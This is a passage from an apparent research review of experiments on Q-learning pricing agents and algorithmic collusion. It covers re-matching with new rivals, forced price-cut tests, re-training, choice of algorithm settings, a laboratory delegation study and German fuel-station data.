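This experiment does not show that training with several partners prevents the loss, because the re-paired agents had already met all three possible rivals during training. Arslan and colleagues tested plain Q-learning agents with unfamiliar rivals from separate training runs. Agents that had kept one partner lost 0.28, and agents that had trained with three lost 0.18. The difference of 0.10 is in the expected direction, but its confidence interval includes zero. Even the agents trained with three partners lost a good deal, and three may be too few to teach an agent how to deal with a fourth.

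### A rival with different costs

A firm may know even less about its competitor than these tests assume. Eschenbaum and colleagues therefore matched frozen agents that had trained at different cost levels. Each agent kept its own cost but faced a new rival whose cost differed from its training partner's. The profit index fell by 72% on average. Its mean in training was about 0.80, so its mean after re-matching was about 0.22.

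One part of the test's design makes it easier for the agents to keep profits high. Product quality again rises with cost, so each firm's best margin stays the same, and the agents would only have to account for the difference in cost when interpreting the rival's prices.

A Q-table cannot make this shift. Suppose a firm with a cost of 1.00 and a monopoly price of 1.925 meets a rival with a cost of 1.50 and a monopoly price of 2.425. The rival trained against another firm with a cost of 1.50, where the Nash price was 1.973. If the lower-cost firm charges its monopoly price of 1.925, the rival's table has it respond as it would to a price below the Nash level, even though the lower-cost firm is not undercutting. The lower-cost firm's table, in turn, has it respond to 2.425 as it would to a price far above the monopoly level.

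The breakdown was most severe when costs were equal or nearly equal. When costs differed more, the profit index was often higher, but Eschenbaum and colleagues attribute this mainly to the lower-cost firm's high profits. An average over both firms can therefore overstate how well they coordinate. If one firm's index is 0.60 and the other's is 0, the average is 0.30, but the first firm may only be benefiting from the other's poorly adapted prices.

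### Agents that see only their own last price

One way to keep agents from overfitting to the details of a rival's behavior is to hide those details. Eschenbaum and colleagues trained agents whose state contained only their own last price, so each table had 20 rows instead of 400. Training led to high profits only at the higher cost levels. But the agents earned practically the same profit with partners they had not trained with as they had in training, whether that profit was high or low.

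For frozen agents, this result follows almost directly from the design. Each agent sets its price based only on its own previous price, so from a given starting price it charges the same sequence of prices against any rival. Only a different starting price could change the outcome, and when Eschenbaum and colleagues restarted the original pairs from random prices, the outcome stayed virtually the same. The same reasoning explains why Arslan and colleagues found a loss of only 0.02 among agents that could not see their rivals' prices.

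The high price survives because the agents cannot react to their rival. This also means that neither can punish a price cut, so the result is not evidence of enforcement. Arslan and colleagues found that when rivals' prices were hidden, a price cut by an agent that had kept one partner was immediately profitable from 80% of the starting points they tested, and the rival did not respond. They decided to make this calculation after seeing the data.

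In the experiment by Eschenbaum and colleagues, agents that could see only their own price also earned less if they kept updating their tables than if the tables were frozen. They may have learned that undercutting a rival that doesn't react is profitable, but the researchers did not test this explanation.

Eschenbaum and colleagues conclude that the greater danger may lie in how firms design their agents. Competitors could train their agents separately and still charge high prices when they meet in the market, if they had coordinated on what information the agents use. Competition authorities should therefore look for coordination before the agents enter the market. The experiments support this argument for firms that all use frozen agents of the same kind. But a firm that secretly let its agent see its rivals' prices could exploit them, so the arrangement would need some other form of enforcement.

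### Letting strangers learn

Firms may keep training their programs after releasing them. Calvano and colleagues tested this by pairing their trained agents with new partners, with exploration switched off but learning still on. The average profit index initially fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so they described coordination as "almost completely pair-specific". The index then rose again over tens of thousands of periods. The agents settled in less than a tenth of the time their original training took, though at a somewhat lower profit. When the researchers switched exploration back on, the agents regained their original profits.

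It may seem odd that agents can find new strategies without exploring. They can do so because their tables still contain the high values that they learned with their old partners. Suppose that in a certain state an agent's entry is 6.20 for charging 1.77 and 6.18 for charging 1.66. It charges 1.77, but the new rival undercuts it, so it earns only 0.20 and moves to a state whose highest entry is 6.00. With the usual learning rate and discount factor, the entry for 1.77 becomes

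0.85 × 6.20 + 0.15 × (0.20 + 0.95 × 6.00) = 6.155

This is below 6.18, so the agent will charge 1.66 the next time it is in this state. Each disappointing result lowers an entry and leads the agent to try something else.

Two further results fit this explanation. Calvano and colleagues found that new agents learned to collude almost perfectly without random exploration if every entry in their tables started at a large value. Luo and colleagues scaled the tables of trained agents up or down before matching them with new partners. Agents with lower entries adapted less towards high prices, and those with the lowest entries hardly updated their choices.

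In tests by Eschenbaum and colleagues, agents that kept learning with a new partner also earned average profits above the Nash level during the first 1,000 periods, and fairly high profits once they had settled again. This was true even when the rivals had different costs. Each firm's average profit index ended between 0.65 and 0.88 for every combination of costs, so the gains no longer went mainly to the lower-cost firm.

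Collusion can recover faster if the agents give more weight to new experience. Luo and colleagues trained 500 pairs and sorted the agents by how well they did with their training partner and against a rival that exploits them as much as possible. They then matched agents from different pairs and let them adapt for 10,000 periods. Agents that had colluded in training but were easy to exploit reached a profit index of about 0.70 with each other when both used a learning rate of 0.5 instead of the usual 0.15.

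That figure depends on both firms choosing the same kind of agent and the same learning rate. Luo and colleagues also calculated the average profit index for each of ten combinations of agent type and learning rate when played against all ten, and these averages ranged from 0.28 to 0.41. Agents that learn while playing a new partner can therefore earn more than the competitive profit within 10,000 periods, but a firm that doesn't know what program its rival uses should expect a profit index much lower than 0.70.

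### What the tests imply for real markets

Tests of frozen agents and tests of learning agents measure different things about what happens after a firm releases its program. The frozen test measures what an agent learned in training, and it more closely matches firms that test a program, release it and leave it unchanged until the next version. The evidence suggests that if two such firms trained their Q-learning agents separately, high prices would largely disappear on the first day and would not return while both programs stayed the same.

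The learning test measures whether the two agents can find a new way to keep prices high, and how long this takes. It applies to firms whose agents continue to learn from actual sales. If prices recover in this test, that does not show that the agents' original strategies worked with new partners, because the agents may have learned new ones. A price collapse in the frozen test also does not show that a market with learning agents will remain competitive.

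How long recovery takes depends on how often firms change their prices. Luo and colleagues use Amazon's 15-minute price updates as a guide. At that rate, the 40,000 periods over which Calvano and colleagues followed their re-matched agents would last about 14 months. That is short compared with the original training, which Luo and colleagues put at around 1.5 million periods, or more than 40 years. But a firm would earn less than the full collusive profit while the agents learned, and its rival might replace its own program before they finished.

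In a workshop abstract on their experiments, Eschenbaum and colleagues report that further learning restores collusion only in the environment where the learning takes place, even after agents have learned in several environments in turn. Agents may therefore have to learn to collude again each time a rival is replaced, and having adapted to earlier rivals may not help them.

But frequent changes do not always bring prices down to the competitive level. Calvano and colleagues trained agents in a market where an additional firm entered and left at random, staying for 1,000 or 10,000 periods on average. The average profit index was a little under 0.60, compared with 0.85 in the stable market. These agents had an easier task than agents that face a series of new partners, because the same firm kept returning and their tables had separate entries for the periods when it was absent.

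## What keeps the price high inside a trained pair

Two Q-learning agents that trained together usually keep their prices high with each other, but their prices fall when they are paired with agents they did not train with. Researchers disagree about why the trained pair's prices stay high. Each agent may avoid cutting its price because its rival would punish the cut, or it may not have learned which cuts are profitable. Punishment would still deter a firm that searched for profitable cuts, but if the agents have only overlooked those cuts, prices will stay high only until one of the firms finds one.

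### The forced-deviation test

Calvano and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations by forcing deviations. Once a trained pair had settled, they made one agent charge, for a single period, the most profitable price given its rival's current price. That agent then went back to following its own table, as the rival had done throughout. They tracked both prices and added up the discounted profit of the agent that had cut its price.

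In most of the 1,000 pairs, prices fell after one agent was forced to cut its price, then returned to their old level within about five to seven periods. Where both agents had been charging 1.78, the rival responded with a price of about 1.54, whether the forced cut was large or small. The agent that cut its price lost 3–4% of its discounted profit on average. Across all pairs, the cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

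Calvano and colleagues interpret this pattern of a price cut, retaliation and a return to high prices as punishment followed by forgiveness. Their interpretation matters because economists generally use "collusion" only for high prices that firms sustain by rewarding restraint and punishing price cuts.

The researchers had two further reasons to think the agents were punishing price cuts. First, after a small forced cut, both agents lowered their prices even more before the recovery began. The researchers argued that a system merely drifting back to its resting point would be unlikely to move further away first, but a punishment could produce this pattern. Second, the agents priced almost competitively when punishment could not work. With a discount factor of 0.35, future losses count for little, and the profit index fell to 0.16. Agents with no memory of past prices earned only slightly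 more than the spacing of the price grid would explain.

### Five checks on frozen pairs

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso repeated the test on their 1,024 frozen pairs and found the same pattern. The rival cut its price in 1,013 pairs, and prices returned to their old level or cycle in 1,006. They then ran five checks to see whether punishment was the right explanation.

They first forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. If both agents charge 1.78 and one moves to 1.925, its own profit falls from 0.323 to 0.262 while its rival's rises to 0.395, so there is little reason to punish the increase. Yet in 960 of the 1,024 pairs the rival responded by cutting its price, to about 1.51 on average, and prices then returned as they do after an undercut.

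Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, reported price wars after price rises. They also found that agents can settle on outcomes worse than the Nash equilibrium and punish departures from those too. The agents therefore seem to punish departures from whatever price they have settled on, which would make that price persist whether it is high or low.

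This finding does not rule out punishment. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) point out in *Algorithmic collusion* that some standard collusive strategies also punish price rises. Under grim trigger, for example, a firm charges the agreed price until any firm prices above or below it, and then charges the Nash price forever. Calvano and colleagues still find it puzzling that agents learn such behavior by trial and error.

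Every frozen pair ends in constant prices or a cycle, but the outcome can depend on the starting prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso followed each pair from all 225 starting points. In 914 pairs (89%), every starting point led to the same outcome. These pairs must therefore return to their old prices or cycle after a disturbance, whatever its cause.

To find out how much of this comes from training, they filled tables with random numbers and ran the same test.

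| | Trained pairs | Random tables |
|---|---|---|
| Forced cuts followed by an exact return | 99.2% | 70.4% |
| Mean number of periods until the return | 5.1 | 14.1 |
| Mean share of starting points that lead to the most common outcome | 99.3% | 77.5% |

A return alone is therefore poor evidence of a learned strategy, since random tables produce one most of the time. Training does make the return faster and more reliable. It must also have produced the low prices before the return, because an agent with a randomly filled table would respond to a cut with an average price of 1.70. But low prices in unfamiliar situations need not be punishments. The agents may have learned them early in training, when their rivals chose mostly at random and a price near 1.58 was the best reply.

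A table can assign any price to any situation, so after a small price cut, two agents that follow their tables can move further from their usual prices before returning to them. The further fall in prices after such a cut therefore doesn't settle the question either.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each frozen agent with a scripted opponent that plays grim trigger. They started both at the cooperative price, because random starting prices would have triggered the opponent's punishment immediately. Within four periods, 77% of the agents undercut the opponent, which set off permanent punishment, and these agents never went back to cooperating. Against nine scripted opponents, including one that always charges the monopoly price, the agents' mean price index was only 0.155.

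The agents evidently have no general rule for dealing with a rival that punishes, but the result is weaker evidence about how they treat their own partners. An agent could punish every departure from 1.78 in its own pair and still behave erratically when play starts from a price that its pair never charged. It also cannot learn from the opponent's response, because its table is frozen.

A separate check compared each agent's reactions to its rival's price with the replies that would earn the most in a single period. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if the two always rose together, averaged 0.18 and ranged from −0.70 to 0.84. The agents have clearly not learned the economics of the market, but this result also doesn't rule out punishment. An agent that charges 1.78 after a rival's price of 1.78 and the Nash price after any other would enforce the high price, even though its reactions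 would not follow the most profitable single-period replies.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also checked whether a table of 225 rows can hold a punishment rule, by writing two such rules by hand into tables of that size. One charges the Nash price only while the rival undercuts. The other charges it permanently once the rival has undercut, and uses its own last price to track whether punishment has begun. When a scripted rival undercut for five periods, both rules worked as intended. The agents' tables could have held a clear punishment rule, so its absence must come from the way the agents learn.

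### Retaliation without an equilibrium

The forced-deviation test also has a logical gap, which den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) demonstrate in *Artificial Collusion* using a market with only two prices, High (the monopoly price) and Low (the Nash price). Two firms follow tables under which both charge Low for one period if firm A alone has just charged Low, and High in every other case.

If an experimenter forces firm A to cut its price, the usual pattern appears. Firm A earns 0.368 instead of 0.337 for one period, then both firms charge Low and each earn 0.223, and after that both return to High. Firm A loses from the cut at any discount factor above about 0.27. But firm B can charge Low forever without a response from firm A, raising firm B's profit by 9% in every period. The two strategies are therefore not an equilibrium, although a test on firm A alone suggests that punishment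 protects the high price.

Testing firm B would have revealed the problem in this example. In general, testing one kind of deviation by one firm cannot show that no deviation is profitable.

With two prices there are 256 pairs of strategies, so the researchers could check them all. They found two equilibria with a high price and some form of punishment. In one, both firms play grim trigger. In the other, both play win-stay, lose-shift, which returns to the high price after one period of punishment. They then trained 1,000 pairs of Q-learning agents. About 57% did not reach either equilibrium, yet both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time. A substantial share of the high prices therefore came from pairs that were not in a collusive equilibrium.

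### One cut loses, but a longer plan pays

With 15 prices the number of strategy pairs has 530 digits, so nobody can check them one by one. But it is easy to find the best possible response to one particular partner. Once that partner is frozen, it charges a known price f(s) in each state s, and the other agent faces an ordinary single-player problem. The most it can earn from state s onwards satisfies

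V(s) = max over p of [π(p, f(s)) + δ × V(p, f(s))]

Here p is the agent's own price, π is its profit for the period, and the pair (p, f(s)) is the next state. A computer can start with a guess for all 225 values and apply the formula to every state repeatedly. With a discount factor of 0.95, the largest error shrinks by at least 5% with each pass, so the values soon become exact for practical purposes. The calculation covers every possible plan, including plans that respond to the partner's retaliation.

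Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used it alongside the original profitability test.

| Deviation | Result |
|---|---|
| Cut for one period, then return to the learned policy | Unprofitable in 92% of pairs |
| Best possible plan against the frozen partner | Raises discounted profit by 17.5% on average |

The one-period price cut gained about 0.035 at first but lost 0.208 afterwards, for an average net loss of 0.173. The best plan, however, had a median gain of 16.2% and a maximum of 93.7%. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best response to their partner, and both agents were doing so in just one pair.

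The two results are compatible because the one-period test changes only one decision. After the forced cut, the agent goes back to a policy that may work badly in the unfamiliar situation. A made-up example with the standard demand formula shows how much this can matter. Two agents have settled at a price of 1.78. One, the cutter, departs from this price in period 1, and its partner follows a fixed table.

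| Period | One cut: cutter / partner | Cutter's profit | Longer plan: cutter / partner | Cutter's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 / 1.78 | 0.355 | 1.62 / 1.78 | 0.355 |
| 2 | 1.54 / 1.54 | 0.250 | 1.50 / 1.54 | 0.252 |
| 3 | 1.66 / 1.66 | 0.292 | 1.62 / 1.85 | 0.383 |
| 4 onwards | 1.78 / 1.78 | 0.323 | 1.62 / 1.85 | 0.383 |
| Discounted total | | 6.40 | | 7.51 |

Without any cut, the discounted total is 6.46, so the single cut loses 1% and the longer plan gains 16%. The longer plan works because, if the cutter charges 1.50 rather than 1.54 in period 2, the partner's table makes the partner raise its price to 1.85 and stay there, even though the cutter keeps undercutting it. The cutter's old policy never leads the original pair into this situation.

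The example also shows why a pair can return to its old price from every starting point and still be open to exploitation. The return depends on both firms' tables, so if one firm replaces its table with a better plan, prices can follow a different path.

### A conflict with the earlier equilibrium results

The 17.5% figure seems at first to conflict with what Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020. In about half of all their pairs, both agents played best responses along their settled path. The average loss from imperfect play there was only 0.2%, and they concluded that even a very smart opponent could hardly exploit the agents.

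Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier calculation measured only how much an agent could gain by changing one decision on the settled path and then following its old policy. The 2020 paper is ambiguous on this point. It describes solving a system of linear equations, which suits a fixed future policy better than a fully optimal one, but it also refers to best responses to the rival's strategy.

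The sizes of the two losses are consistent if the narrower interpretation is right. Calvano and colleagues found an average loss of 1.8% over all 225 states, well above the 0.2% on the settled path. If a firm could gain 0.9% of total discounted profit by improving a single decision, and could do so in every period, the gains would add up to about 17.5% at a discount factor of 0.95. A firm that plans ahead can therefore gain a lot from correcting small mistakes in many off-path states.

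Courthoud's *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* provides independent evidence of such opportunities. It reports that a learning algorithm can exploit a collusive opponent whose strategy stays fixed. The successful strategy was likewise more complex than a single undercut.

A difference in training could also account for part of the gap. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained their main population for a fixed two million periods and restarted the market from random prices every 10,000 periods. Calvano and colleagues trained each pair without restarts until its policies stopped changing. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs that way, the average gain from the best plan fell to 10.4%, and one-period cuts still lost money in all five. Five pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that the training procedure affects the size of the gain without eliminating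 it.

The evidence also covers only tabular agents with one demand formula, one 15-price grid and one discount factor. Neural-network agents adjust their behavior in many similar situations at once, so they may leave fewer isolated weak spots. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not settle whether such agents learn real punishment rules.

### Why the agents miss the better plan

Random exploration gives the agents a lot of experience with single price cuts but very little with sequences of cuts. At the exploration decay rate that Calvano and colleagues examine most closely, an agent whose pair has settled by the millionth period will still try any particular price cut about 300 more times. It can therefore learn quite well what happens if it cuts once and then follows its usual policy.

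The longer plan in the example requires two particular unusual prices in a row. An agent that has not yet learned the plan will charge them only if it explores in two successive periods and happens to pick the right price both times. The expected number of such sequences after the millionth period is about 0.2, so most agents would never try the plan after that point. Even one success would move the relevant entry only 15% of the way towards its new value.

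The agents did explore these situations earlier, but their rivals were still choosing many prices at random. About 86% of all random choices occur in the first 500,000 periods. Entries from this early experience can be badly wrong once the rival's behaviour has settled. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso call this narrowing of experience a funnel, and they also attribute the lower prices on finer grids to it.

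On this account, their conclusion that collusion survives because "deviation is never tried" needs qualifying. Agents do try individual price cuts, which may be why those cuts are so rarely profitable under the final policies. But late in training they almost never try a sustained deviation that adapts to the rival's response.

Exploration also has to fade before punishment can become worthwhile. In the two-price market, den Boer and colleagues calculate that grim trigger is an equilibrium only when agents choose at random less than about 52% of the time, and win-stay, lose-shift only below about 29%. At higher rates, an agent can learn too little from a rival's price about how the rival will respond to a cut. In their simulations, hardly any pairs played win-stay, lose-shift before exploration had fallen far enough, and many adopted it soon afterwards.

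If exploration fades too quickly, however, agents rarely find the collusive equilibria.

| Decay rate of exploration (β) | Runs that reach a collusive equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 16% |
| 0.0001 | 46% |
| 0.00001 | 54% |
| 0.000001 | 55% |

Slower decay helps a good deal at first, but the last two steps add little. Longer training alone may therefore not bring every trained pair to an equilibrium, which is consistent with the 10.4% gain that remained in the five retrained pairs.

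### Genuine and spurious collusion

In their 2023 paper, Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine if punishment sustains the high price and spurious if the agents merely miss an opportunity to earn more. They accept that spurious collusion occurs. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had found high prices among agents that could not remember past prices and among agents that maximized only current profit, and punishment could not sustain high prices in either case.

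Calvano and colleagues attribute those prices to the way the agents explored. The agents started with unrealistically high estimates of what each price would earn and switched whenever a price earned less than estimated, rather than choosing at random. An agent can therefore underestimate a good price, because it may have tried that price when its rival was charging very little and never tried it again.

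To test this, the researchers simulated a market with identical products, a unit cost of 1 and a monopoly price of 2. Agents without memory that explored at random almost always settled at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. Agents with high starting entries settled on much higher prices. With a one-period memory, the random explorers still priced competitively if they cared little about the future, but earned over 80% of monopoly profits if they were patient enough. These patient agents punished forced price cuts, while agents with high starting entries did not if they were impatient or had no memory.

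The experiment is good evidence that random exploration prevents the crudest failures, but it does not show that the patient agents' strategies are equilibria, because it relies on the same one-period test. The effect of patience is also imperfect evidence. Calvano and colleagues themselves noted in 2020 that the discount factor affects how quickly new experience replaces old, so lowering it changes the learning process as well as the value of future profits.

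Lopes de Moraes and De Losso place their pairs between genuine and spurious collusion. The genuine part is that retaliation deters a one-period price cut. It doesn't deter the most profitable plan, so the high price also depends on the agents missing that plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso compare this to a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each player is right about everything that happens in normal play but may be wrong about what would happen otherwise. Chica and colleagues make the same comparison for their agents, which lock in a high price without ever having tried to undercut it. That collusion is purely spurious, since the agents' tables need not contain any punishment.

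These readings lead to different predictions about when the high price would end. If collusion is fully genuine, a firm's program can search for a better response and will find none. If it is purely spurious, the first firm to test a simple price cut will find that it increases its profit. In the audited pairs, the high price should survive accidental cuts and brief experiments, but not a rival that can work out a long plan against the pair's fixed tables.

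It is less certain how soon a real firm would find such a plan. Calvano and colleagues argue that firms would quickly discard algorithms that grossly fail to optimise. A gain of 17.5% would give firms a strong incentive to look for something better, but the exact calculation requires the rival's complete table, which a competitor would not normally have.

### Learning errors that reinforce each other

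Banchio and Mantegazza propose a mechanism, which they call spontaneous coupling, that can keep prices high without agents punishing each other or settling on a fixed price. Calvano and colleagues summarise the model, in which two Q-learning agents play a prisoner's dilemma with no memory of earlier rounds, so each agent's Q-table has only two entries, one for cooperating and one for defecting. Without memory, the agents should learn to defect, but they may instead alternate between the two actions.

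The error arises because both agents learn at the same time. In the two-price market, Low earns more than High whichever price the rival charges. It earns 0.368 rather than 0.337 against High, and 0.223 rather than 0.118 against Low. But if the agents happen to switch prices together, each earns 0.337 when it charges High and 0.223 when it charges Low, so High appears to be the better price. Each agent attributes the effect of its rival's switch to its own price. As long as the switches coincide, neither has the experience that would correct the mistake.

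In the model, an agent's estimates for cooperating and defecting can move along the boundary where they are equal, which keeps the agents alternating between the two actions. This is possible because an agent updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken, and the estimate for defecting changes faster. More random exploration breaks the pattern, because an agent that acts out of step with the other learns what defecting really earns. Neutral starting values also lead the agents to defect, and agents that update both estimates after every round are less prone to misjudging what defecting earns.

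High prices sustained by coupling would be fragile in a different way from those in the frozen pairs, because coupling requires both agents to keep learning in step. It could end if one firm froze its program or explored more, even if that firm wasn't trying to exploit its rival. Coupling cannot directly explain why frozen agents keep their prices high, because their estimates no longer change. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that coupled errors may instead have drawn both agents towards a high price during training, and that the end of exploration then left those errors in place. This link remains a conjecture, because the model of coupling has no memory, while their agents do.

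## When one firm re-trains or changes its algorithm

In the frozen pairs, a firm could profit by switching to a different plan, so prices stay high only while neither firm looks for one. Real firms do revise their programs: one may re-train its program while its rival's stays fixed, both programs may keep learning from live sales, or a firm may replace its program with a different kind. Evidence about one of these changes does not apply to the others.

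### Re-training against a fixed rival

Courthoud's preliminary paper *Algorithmic Collusion Detection* tests what happens when only one firm re-trains. He first trains two Q-learning agents together until they settle, which usually takes 500,000 to 1.5 million periods. He then freezes one agent's Q-table and restarts the other's exploration schedule, so that the second agent explores and settles again.

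He runs this test on three kinds of rival:

- a rival that sees only its own last price, in a market with five possible prices and closer substitutes than usual (μ = 0.05);
- a rival that sees both firms' last prices, as in the standard test market;
- a rival that always charges the Nash price.

Re-training raised the agent's profit against the first two rivals but not against the third. Courthoud plots these gains but gives no percentages. He proposes re-training as a test for collusion, because an agent that can exploit its rival after re-training must have been passing up profit before.

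### What a gain from re-training reveals

The experiment in which rivals see only their own price casts doubt on this reading. When Courthoud forced one of these agents to cut its price, its rival did not react, but the agent charged an even lower price in the next period before raising it again. Courthoud calls this self-punishment. Because a single exploratory cut led to these low prices and the agent rarely tried two in a row, it had not learned to undercut. Re-training still produced a gain, even though neither firm threatened the other.

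The demand formula for the standard test market shows how wrong the test can be. In the table below, the rival's rule is fixed, and the gain is the increase in profit per period from the best possible re-training.

| Rival's fixed rule | Agent's old price | Agent's best price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1.473 (Nash) | 1.473 | 1.473 | 0% |
| Always 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.52 | 1% |
| Always 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.57 | 6% |
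| Always 1.925 (monopoly) | 1.925 | 1.66 | 22% |
| Always 1.473 (Nash) | 1.70 | 1.473 | 20% |
| Grim trigger at 1.925 | 1.925 | 1.925 | 0% |

A rival that always charges 1.70 or 1.925 does not punish price cuts. It may just have learned badly, yet re-training against it still produces a gain. In the fifth row, the rival is fully competitive, and the gain comes from correcting the agent's own mistake. This 20% gain is close to the 17.5% average that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated for trained pairs, so the size of a gain does not indicate its cause.

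The last row is a textbook cartel, but the test would not flag it as collusive, because a firm cannot gain by undercutting a grim-trigger rival. An agent that began re-training with random prices would set off permanent punishment and end up with only the Nash profit.

Re-training therefore detects strategies that a rival can exploit, which is different from detecting collusion. Courthoud's only competitive comparison, a rival fixed at the Nash price, cannot reveal this difference. The test would also flag almost every pair of Q-learning agents, because at least one agent could have switched to a better strategy in all but one of the pairs that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso examined.

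Whatever the gain is called, however, the experiment suggests that high prices two Q-learning agents reach together are unlikely to survive if one firm re-trains thoroughly and the other does nothing.

Courthoud accepts that authorities could not force firms to take the test, because exploration is expensive and every other firm would have to stop learning. He therefore tried a version that uses only one firm's records. For each price in each situation, it takes the most recent profit and the situation that followed, then calculates the best policy from these records. Against colluding rivals that saw both prices, the new policies chose more competitive prices but did not earn significantly higher profits. Courthoud suspects that they overfitted the data, which is plausible because the method uses only one observation of the rival's response to each price in each situation, and many of these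 observations may date from before the rival's policy settled. This version is therefore much less reliable than the full test.

### From one learner to two

A firm whose profits suddenly fall will probably change its program. Suppose two firms both charge 1.70 and neither program reacts to the other's price. The first firm re-trains and cuts its price to 1.57, so its rival's profit drops from 0.304 to 0.235. If the firms then take turns re-training, each against the other's latest version, the next three prices are 1.52, 1.49 and 1.48. After four updates in total, the latest price is within 0.01 of the Nash price.

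This calculation does not cover programs that react to each other, and when agents learn simultaneously, the effect can be the opposite. In the re-matching experiments, agents that kept learning with a new partner recovered much of their lost profit. Courthoud argues that agents learn to collude when their exploration fades at the same time, but that an agent that explores while its rival sticks to a settled strategy learns to exploit that strategy.

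Many firms would face an intermediate case, in which a trained agent that can still adapt meets a rival starting from scratch. Frick lists as an open question whether further training would be enough for the experienced agent to reach collusion with the newcomer. Neither the frozen tests nor the re-matching of two experienced agents can answer it.

### Which algorithms would firms keep?

Changing a program's settings can also change the outcome, so choosing settings is a game between firms. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) simulate this game in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* to find pairs of settings that neither firm wants to leave.

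In their market, two firms sell identical products that cost nothing to produce, and each picks a price from 0 to 6. The cheaper firm serves all demand, which is 6 minus its price, and firms that charge the same price split it. Each designer chooses a learning rate, an exploration rate and a discount factor for a Q-learning agent. With ten values for each, there are 1,000 possible designs and a million pairings. The researchers simulated every pairing 40 times, with 40,000 rounds in each simulation, and counted profits from all rounds, including those in which the agents were still learning.

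They found only one pair of settings in which each designer's choice is a best response to the other's. Both designers choose a learning rate of 0.12, an exploration rate of 0.278 and a discount factor of 0.22. The resulting prices are noisy and only slightly above the competitive level.

The discount factor helps to explain why. In this market, grim trigger with a competitive price of 1 as the punishment sustains the monopoly price of 3 only at a discount factor above about 0.64. Each designer cares about average profit over all 40,000 rounds but does best with a program that gives little weight to the future.

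In the pairings with the highest joint profits, one agent learns fast, explores often and gives future profits a lot of weight, while the other learns slowly, explores little and gives them little weight. The slow learner earns more. These pairings would not last if each designer were free to choose its own settings, because at least one could earn more by changing them. Carissimo and colleagues conclude that highly collusive prices require designers to coordinate their settings, and they regard such coordination as explicit collusion.

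That conclusion depends on how the researchers count payoffs. When they counted only the profits from the agents' final strategies, the equilibrium moved to a discount factor of 0.99 and an exploration rate of 0.44. Firms that can train cheaply in a simulator therefore have an incentive to choose patient agents, like those in the standard experiments. The researchers also argue that letting exploration fade is not a rational choice, but all 1,000 designs keep the exploration rate constant. The agents see only the rival's last price, so they cannot learn win-stay, lose-shift, which also depends on their own last price.

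### High prices through commitment

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) suggests that competing firms might keep programs that lead to high prices. It argues that deploying an algorithm is a form of commitment, and that this commitment can raise prices without any threat of punishment.

In the standard test market, suppose one firm installs a program that always charges 1.65, and its rival responds with the most profitable price, about 1.55. As long as the first firm keeps this program, it earns 0.237 and the rival earns 0.300, compared with 0.223 each at the Nash price. The first firm would like to undercut its rival, but if it changed its program, the rival would respond again.

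In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) model firms that choose rules that depend on rivals' prices and may update at different speeds. They reach a related result, that simple pricing algorithms can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium. This does not contradict the result of Carissimo and colleagues, because firms in their model choose settings for a learning algorithm instead of choosing pricing rules directly.

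A high price that relies on commitment should be sensitive to how often firms replace their programs, because frequent replacement weakens the commitment. But re-training doesn't weaken it if each firm ends up with the same rule as before.

### Do people keep using a collusive program?

Firms may stop using a pricing program even if no rival can exploit it. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025) let laboratory participants choose whether to use a trained Q-learning agent that plays win-stay, lose-shift. The agent was not trained further during the experiment.

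The 300 participants sold identical products in pairs and chose whole-number prices from 0 to 5. Sixty simulated customers bought from the cheaper seller if its price was at most 4. Each participant played five repeated games, each with a new random partner. After every round, the game had a 95% chance of continuing. One group of 100 set their own prices. A second group could hand over all pricing decisions for a whole game, and a third could ask for recommendations and override them.

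When both sellers delegated, they charged 4 in every round and each earned 120. Across all five games, delegating also paid better on average whatever the other seller did:

| | Rival delegates | Rival sets prices |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate | 120.0 | 57.5 |
| Set own prices | 95.2 | 50.3 |

By these averages, when both sellers delegate, neither would gain by stopping alone. But the share of sellers who delegated fell by about five percentage points per game, and after the first game both sellers delegated in only about a quarter of markets.

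Normann and colleagues trace much of the decline to sellers who kept undercutting the program. Such a seller charges 3 against the program's 4 and earns 180, then matches the program's punishment price of 1 and earns 30. The program then returns to 4, and the cycle repeats. The undercutter averages 105 per round, less than the 120 from cooperating, while the seller who delegated averages 15. This happened in 44 of the 127 mixed markets, where sellers who delegated earned 21.1 per round, compared with 90.4 in the others. The researchers conclude that many participants were willing to give up some profit to beat their opponent.

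Prices followed the same pattern. The table gives the average of the lower price in each market, calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| Group | First game | Fifth game |
|---|---|---|
| No program available | 2.52 | 3.12 |
| Full delegation possible | 3.16 | 2.72 |
| Recommendations possible | 2.09 | 2.22 |

In the recommendation group, participants often charged more than 1 when the program recommended punishment. The program recommends 4 again only after both sellers have charged 1, so these overrides prolonged the low prices.

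The experiment shows that users can abandon a strategy even when it is stable against a profit-maximising rival. But laboratory participants with small stakes may be more spiteful than pricing managers, and because they were randomly re-paired, they had no lasting relationship to protect. The result is a warning about markets that mix people and programs, but it doesn't show how many firms would abandon their software.

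### German fuel stations

Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German fuel stations from January 2016 to December 2018. Pricing software that its suppliers described as artificial intelligence became widely available in Germany in 2017.

The researchers could not see which stations used the pricing software, so they looked for abrupt changes in three habits: how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how fast it responded to rivals. A station counted as an adopter if at least two of these habits changed most sharply within the same four weeks. Stations that adopt may differ from others in ways that also affect their profits, so the researchers used adoption by other stations of the same brand to isolate the effect of the software.

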